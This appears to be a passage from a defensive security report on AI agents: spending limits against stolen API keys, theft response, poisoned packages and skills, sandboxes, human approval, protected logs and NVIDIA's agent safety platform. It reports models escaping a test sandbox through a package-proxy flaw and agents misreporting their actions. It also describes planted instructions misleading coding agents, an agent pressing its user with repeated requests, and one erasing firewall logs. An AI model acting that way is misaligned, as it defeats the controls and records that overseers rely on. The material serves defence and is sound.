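The last row describes a daily billing alert only if somebody acts on it at once. Tracking spending faster can be cheap. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two versions of a limit that a team can build itself. One has a delay of about an hour and costs $3.50 a month, and the other works almost immediately and costs $15.50 a month.

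A thief can also use up whatever remains of the budget before the limit applies:

loss = unused budget + rate of spending × delay

Suppose a company has a monthly limit of $50,000 and has spent $10,000 when the theft begins. A thief who spends $100,000 a day would use the remaining $40,000 in less than ten hours, and a 15-minute delay in enforcing the limit would add only $1,040. With a delay this short, the size of the limit matters much more. A company that normally spends $1,000 a day could set a daily limit of $3,000 and lose about a tenth as much on the first day.

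The spending limits described in OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and AWS's documentation are monthly, so a daily limit usually requires a gateway or a self-built control. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that checks every request and can cap each developer's daily spending.

A security team needs a rate limit to guard against bursts of requests. In CrowdStrike's case, the first 200,000 requests came in two minutes, 13 minutes before a 15-minute cut-off would have taken effect. Anthropic's highest standard limit for any one model is 13,000 requests a minute, about an eighth of that rate. Anthropic can also apply a "ramp limit", which restricts how far a customer's use may rise above its recent peak from one minute to the next. A thief would then have to increase use gradually, giving the owner more time to react. The ramp limit does not apply to requests sent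 in batches.

### When a hard limit stops a real service

A program cannot easily distinguish theft from a successful product launch, because both can cause a sudden rise in usage. A hard limit will shut down a shop's chatbot if many customers suddenly start using it. A thief can also cause an outage by using up the budget.

The severity of reaching a spending limit depends on the provider. OpenAI returns an error until the owner raises the limit or the month ends. AWS stops every resource in the project, including those unrelated to AI, and permanently deletes the project's data if the owner takes no action for 90 days. An optional earlier control can delete a customised model that costs too much, and the owner then has to retrain it. AWS intends its limits mainly for experiments and learning. To make accidental stops less likely, it rejects any limit below its estimate of the month's spending.

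Google Cloud says services may need up to an hour to recover after the owner lifts a cap. The cap then does not trigger again that month unless the owner raises the amount, so one false alarm can leave a project unprotected for weeks. Limits can also malfunction. In a single complaint, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user reported that Google had blocked a project for over 15 hours when its spending was less than half the cap. The cause is unknown.

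Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that hard spending limits should be the default and that customers who don't want one should have to opt out. He expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is probably true of test projects and small firms, but a company whose customers depend on the service at night may reasonably disagree. Such a company can put experiments in a separate project with a tight limit and give the live service a higher limit, with alerts early enough for someone to step in.

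Alerts also have gaps. AWS's tool for detecting unusual costs did not cover other companies' models on Bedrock, such as Claude, until 19 August 2026 (AWS, 2026).

### Responding to a theft

The order of the response matters, because a thief with several identities can keep using one while the team cancels another.

1. Block model calls across the whole account. On AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission the thief has granted. This also stops the company's own services, so a team that is sure only one key is affected can skip this step.
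2. Cancel the stolen credentials and end open sessions.
3. Copy the logs and billing records to a safe place.
4. Remove the users, keys, policies and linked projects that the thief created, and restore any logging or limits the thief changed.
5. Find out how the credential leaked, and replace other secrets stored in the same place.
6. Report the theft to the provider and dispute the charges, with the times, identities and network addresses of the unauthorised calls.
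7. Restore service with new, restricted credentials.

The log of model calls shows whether the theft has stopped sooner than the bill does. Google Cloud's detailed costs can take more than 24 hours to appear, and PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted all their keys.

### Who pays

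The provider bills the account owner first. Unit 42, which has handled such cases, writes that victims have "very little recourse" to recover the money and that the cost could bankrupt a small business. It gives no figures on how many victims asked for or received a refund.

The providers' guidance on spending limits does not set a general rule for who pays when a key is stolen. Google holds customers responsible for spending that exceeds a cap because of delayed reporting, and its documentation on caps makes no exception for theft, but this rule covers only the excess caused by the delay. A company should therefore ask its provider in advance who would pay for a thief's usage, and budget as if it will have to pay.

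## How can a security team limit the harm from poisoned components and misled agents?

Short-lived keys and spending limits protect an account from outsiders but do much less against a poisoned package or a misled agent already working inside the company with permissions the company gave it. Scanners miss some malicious components and models sometimes obey planted text, so a security team should assume that something malicious will eventually get in. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls it current best practice to assume that a model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. The advice applies even without an attacker, because models behave unpredictably.

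### Inventories and approved catalogues

When a poisoned package is reported, a security team first has to find out whether the company uses it. That can be hard, because a package such as LiteLLM may be present only as a dependency of other software. An inventory lists every agent, skill, MCP server, model and package, with its version, its owner and the systems it can reach. It can reduce the search from days to minutes, though it does not prevent an attack.

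Agents are easy to overlook because they can arrive in an update to software the company already has. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports that about 1,280 outside products contained AI in the environments studied for one industry report. Only about 282 (22%) used single sign-on, the shared company login through which a security team normally sees who uses what. The article promotes the security company Reco, which benefits if the gap looks large. It gives the example of Slack Code, launched in August 2026, which lets a user call a coding agent into a chat, where it reads the conversation, writes code and proposes the change. A company that already uses Slack may therefore get a coding agent without ever deciding to adopt one.

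An approved catalogue is a company's own store of reviewed components. The team sets its install tools to use only this store, so a request for anything else fails. This blocks hallucinated packages, misspelled names and bait like the PromptMink packages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and regularly checking that they are still secure. The main drawback is the time reviewers spend.

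The catalogue server also needs protection. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan of ReversingLabs explains how OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, a server that OpenAI had put inside the environment to fetch packages from a public registry so that the models could install tools.

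### Pinning and waiting periods

A pin is stricter if it includes a verified hash, because the install tool then rejects any file whose hash differs from the recorded one. This catches a file swapped under the same version number, and would have exposed the substitution in Plugin4Shell. A matching hash does not show that the file was harmless when the team recorded the hash.

Similar records exist for agent add-ons. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes MCPShield, which reveals unauthorised changes to MCP server configurations by storing their hashes in a lockfile. However, a server that runs on its supplier's machine can start behaving differently without any change to its configuration.

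Every pinned version needs updating eventually, and the new version may be poisoned. With a waiting period, the install tool ignores any release that has been public for less than, say, seven days. The company is relying on somebody else to find the malware first, and the incidents in earlier sections show when that works.

| Malicious release | Time available | Effect of a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
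| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 2.5 hours | Prevents installation |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Under 3 hours | Prevents installation |
| Paperclip skills, July 2026 | 22 days | Delays installation |
| omnicogg skill, 2026 | At least six weeks | Delays installation |
| flatmap-stream, 2018 | 52 days | Delays installation |

The wait works best for popular packages, where many people would notice an attack. The skills in the table stayed available for weeks, so a company would need to make the wait much longer for skills or have a person review each update.

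Waiting also delays security fixes. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM within about 36 hours of its disclosure. If the fix had come out with the disclosure, a company with a seven-day wait would have been exposed for another five and a half days. A one-day wait would have delivered the fix within the 36 hours and still avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. Two releases of one product are too few to show that one day is generally enough, but they suggest that the first day of waiting is more useful than the seventh.

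A team can keep the longer wait and let urgent fixes through by hand. The team then has to know which releases are urgent, and release notes may not identify them. Claude Code's fix for Plugin4Shell, for example, was missing from its release notes. An attacker could also describe a poisoned release as an urgent fix, so someone should review the changes before making an exception.

Even if everyone waits to install new packages, researchers can still discover malware, because they examine packages as soon as they appear, without installing them on a company's working machines. They found the Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages within two hours. Waiting could still delay some discoveries, since it was a user who discovered the March attack on LiteLLM.

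### Sandboxes and outbound connections

If a malicious component gets past these checks, a sandbox limits what it can reach. An agent building an invoice page needs the project folder and a test database, but not the developer's SSH keys, browser passwords or other projects. If the sandbox leaves those out, malware inside it cannot copy them.

Restricting outbound connections makes it harder for malware to send out whatever it finds. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or run agents. It recommends blocking all connections by default where possible, then permitting the necessary ones (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). It also suggests proxies that can interpret traffic to a particular service, because stolen data can leave through a permitted service. For example, an agent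 allowed to download code from GitHub could also publish a secret there. A proxy could allow the download and block the publication.

The NCSC also advises keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model server separate where possible, since an agent may find weaknesses in its own sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in July.

Setting up a sandbox for a skill is partly guesswork. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether the sandbox's limits are right, because the standard does not require a skill to state what it needs. If the limits are too loose, a malicious skill can still do harm, and if they are too tight, a legitimate one stops working.

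Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, is designed to prove that a skill cannot use more permissions than it declares. On Bhardwaj's own test set of 540 skills, it raised no false alarms and, judging by its published scores, found about 250 of the 270 malicious ones. The proof covers only the behaviour that the program models, and a skill can still do harm with the permissions it declares.

### Separate identities with few permissions

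An agent often works through its user's account, so it can do everything the user can, and the company cannot tell from its records which of them took an action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates and only the permissions its task requires. As an example of excessive permissions, they mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person who asked.

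In LiteLLM's October compromise, the intruder benefited from the coding agents' unrestricted token. A narrower token would have made the build system harder to reach, though it would not have kept the intruder out of the agents' system.

A security team can also limit harm by having software check permissions on every request. The agencies describe an invented case in which a company connects an outside scheduling tool to its customer support agent. The agent checks its permissions only once, at start-up. When an attacker later takes over the tool, the agent still relies on the old decision and lets the attacker use functions for managing customer accounts. If the software had checked each request, it could have refused the attacker access to those functions.

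The NCSC advises teams to count API keys, SSH keys and open login sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything an attacker could damage through it. Short-lived credentials reduce that damage, as they do for model accounts.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

A person can stop an action that the software would have allowed, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the NCSC's three levels of human involvement: an agent may suggest actions without taking them, act with a person approving each step, or act alone. Other controls need to be stronger when a person is less involved.

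Approval works only if people read the requests. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. That rate could reflect approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests begin to agree out of habit, but most of the requests may also have deserved approval. A stronger test would mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people approve.

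Careful review is difficult when requests are frequent and malicious ones are rare. Suppose 20 developers each receive 50 approval requests a day. At one minute per request, they would spend almost 17 hours a day in total. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the group would see one about every ten working days, and each developer would see one about every 200 working days.

A misled agent can also wear its user down by asking repeatedly, as the GPT-4o agent did in Trend Micro's test. Asking only once is too little, because of the "consent gap" in skills.

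A company can reduce the number of permission requests by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox and requiring approval only for actions that reach outside it. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, but it suggests that reviewers could give the remaining requests more attention.

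The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But the agents' judgments may not be independent, because different models can make the same mistake. Churilov found that all five tested models invented some of the same package names. A single planted instruction might also mislead several models.

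### Logs outside the agent's reach

A log helps only if an intruder cannot alter it. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access to most of the file system. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, which in practice means sending each record to a separate system immediately.

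Useful records include the agent's identity, the tool it called, the files it opened and any change in its permissions. Recording everything can make an investigation harder, because agents produce long, repetitive logs. Somebody also has to act on warnings, and the NCSC recommends that teams be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. Cutting the connection stops the agent, but it does not stop malware that a package has already started, because the malware does not need the model. The team must also disconnect the machine.

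### One poisoned update, from release to clean-up

Suppose the company with the invoice page uses a popular PDF package. At 10:00 on a Monday, a thief with a stolen publishing token releases a new version. It still creates PDFs, but it also contains an infostealer and plants instructions for coding assistants in a hidden project folder. The company's assistant tries to install the newest version at 11:00, and the registry removes it at 13:00.

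| Control | What happens | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Approved catalogue | The new version is not there, so the assistant gets the old one | Stops it |
| Pinning with a verified hash | The assistant installs the old version | Stops it |
| Waiting period of a day or more | The registry removes the release before the company can install it | Stops it |
| Sandbox | The malware runs but finds no personal passwords or SSH keys | Limits it |
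| Restricted outbound connections | The malware cannot contact the thief's server | Stops the theft, unless a permitted service can carry the data |
| Separate agent identity | The malware finds one short-lived token with few permissions | Limits it |
| Human approval | The developer sees a routine update to a familiar package and agrees | Probably does nothing |
| Inventory | The team quickly finds every machine with the bad version | Shortens it |
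| Logs outside the agent's reach | The team sees what ran and which secrets to replace | Shortens it |

Small differences in set-up can change these results. A catalogue that automatically copies every new release would have delivered the malware. A pin that a developer updated at 11:00 would have done the same, and the hash would have matched because the registry was offering the malicious file.

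Removing the package would also leave the planted instructions behind. The team should check that nobody has shared the hidden folder with colleagues, then delete the whole sandbox and build a new one from a clean copy of the project.

A sandbox around the agent does not protect customers if a poisoned package ships in the finished product, as flatmap-stream did in the Copay wallet. The build system therefore needs the same version pins and waiting periods as the developers' machines, and the finished product needs tests for unexpected connections.

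### A skill that changes after review

Changes to a skill's own files are easier to defend against. If the team keeps a reviewed copy and checks its hash, the agent continues to use the reviewed text. This would have protected anyone who copied the Paperclip skills and their setup guide before 11 July, as long as the agent did not fetch a newer guide from the internet.

A pin, a hash or a waiting period would not have stopped the attack through AIR's brand-landingpage skill, because only the linked web page changed. Restricting outbound connections would have stopped it unless the team had approved AIR's website along with the skill. In that case, a sandbox could still have limited what the new instructions achieved. A person might have noticed a request to send data to the site, but only if the agent needed permission to send it.

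These controls are weakest against a skill that gives biased advice. For example, a sandbox would not have stopped the money-radar skill from showing the user its commission links.

### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA launched a platform that combines several of these controls. Its post *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (2026) compares agents with web pages, which became safer when browsers stopped trusting the pages' code and ran each page in its own sandbox. NVIDIA was responding to reports that agents had escaped from test environments and, in some cases, misreported what they had done.

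One of the platform's two parts, OpenShell, is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that a supervisor program paired with the sandbox checks outbound requests against the company's policy. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, where people can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, the agent never sees real credentials, and the software logs every decision to allow or deny a request. Since late October, OpenShell's gateways have required a login method to start, which avoids the mistake that left many model servers open.

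The optional second part, Sentry, runs on a separate processor, BlueField-4, that sits on the agent's only path to the model. An intruder who controls the main machine should therefore be unable to switch Sentry off. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026) describes how Sentry inspects traffic between the agent and the model and examines the memory of the agent's environment for signs of tampering. A policy can also require the software to match a recorded hash or an approved list of components. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds. A company without this hardware can still use OpenShell.

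Vuksan supports the design but objects that a policy can allow an agent to install a package without checking that the package "is what it claims to be". ReversingLabs sells package inspection and is one of more than 100 organisations working with the platform, so it would gain if customers added inspection to the platform. The objection is still sound, because LiteLLM's October release had the right name and source and a valid signature, and a policy that checked only those would have let it in. Vuksan also quotes NVIDIA's own security chief, Saša Zdjelar, as writing that teams must verify the source and integrity of what agents use.

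The objection is about which components get in, but much of the platform is meant to limit the harm they can do once inside. A poisoned package that passes the policy still runs in a sandbox with restricted connections. Inspection also misses some malicious components, so a company has good reason both to screen components and to contain the ones it admits.

NVIDIA also says the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026). That is plausible, because a check on separate hardware might have blocked the models after they broke the package proxy. But OpenAI had trusted that proxy too, and nobody can rerun the incident to see whether the extra check would have worked.

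### What current guidance asks, and of whom

The most detailed of the government documents is the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the American cyber agency, announced on 1 May with Australian and other partners. Three other frameworks are widely used. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a Top 10 list of risks for agentic applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Google has its Secure AI Framework.

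| Guidance | Main audience | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Low-risk uses only, approved components, separate identities, human approval |
| NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | Organisations that build or run agents | Sandboxes, restricted connections, short-lived credentials, a way to halt agents |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 | People who build and defend agents | Protection against ten risks, including poisoned components, abused identities and misplaced human trust |
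| NIST Cyber AI Profile, preliminary draft, December 2025 | Organisations that manage cyber risk | Securing AI systems, using AI for defence, preparing for attacks that use AI |
| Google's Secure AI Framework, extended to agents in 2025 | Makers and users of models | Clear human control, limited powers, observable actions |

Users have to do most of the work. The joint guidance has the strictest advice for them, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would probably rule out a coding assistant with access to a company's source code and cloud credentials. The NCSC's advice is more flexible, with stronger controls for agents that have more freedom, and the NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it. The NCSC's earlier advice, from May, was to "start small" and "plan for failure", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic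 AI Use*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a shorter list of measures in July. Giving agents few permissions and requiring human approval for high-impact actions are near the top.

The joint guidance recommends that developers of agents and models train agents in simulated environments, include hostile examples and keep testing for unexpected behaviour. The NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model. Better training can reduce the number of successful attacks, and a sandbox limits the harm from those that still succeed.

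None of the five is written mainly for marketplaces. The joint guidance comes close to addressing them where it calls for standard tool descriptions without persuasive language, which would remove one way to influence an agent's choice. Researchers have made more specific proposals. Saha and colleagues, for example, recommend signed statements, public logs and revocation. A marketplace could introduce these once for all its users, whereas a catalogue protects only the company that maintains it.

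### Tested controls and recommended ones

Pinning has the best evidence from a real attack, because it protected users of LiteLLM's official gateway image in March 2026. Data on how long past malicious releases stayed online supports waiting periods, but attackers could adapt by making their malware wait before it acts.

Researchers have tested software that approves or blocks an agent's actions, but the commissioned test of Claude Code's safeguards and Rehberger's attacks on its auto mode gave conflicting results. The July escape proves that a persistent agent can get out of a sandbox, but it does not show how often a well-maintained sandbox stops ordinary malware.

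The support for inventories, separate identities and protected logs comes mainly from official recommendations and from incidents made worse by the lack of these measures. NVIDIA's figures for its platform are self-reported.

A team can test its own set-up without waiting for better studies. It can put a fake password in a sandbox and have an agent install a harmless package that tries to read the password and send it to a server the team controls. The test should show whether the sandbox kept the package from reading the password, whether the network blocked the connection, whether the log recorded the attempt, and whether anyone responded.
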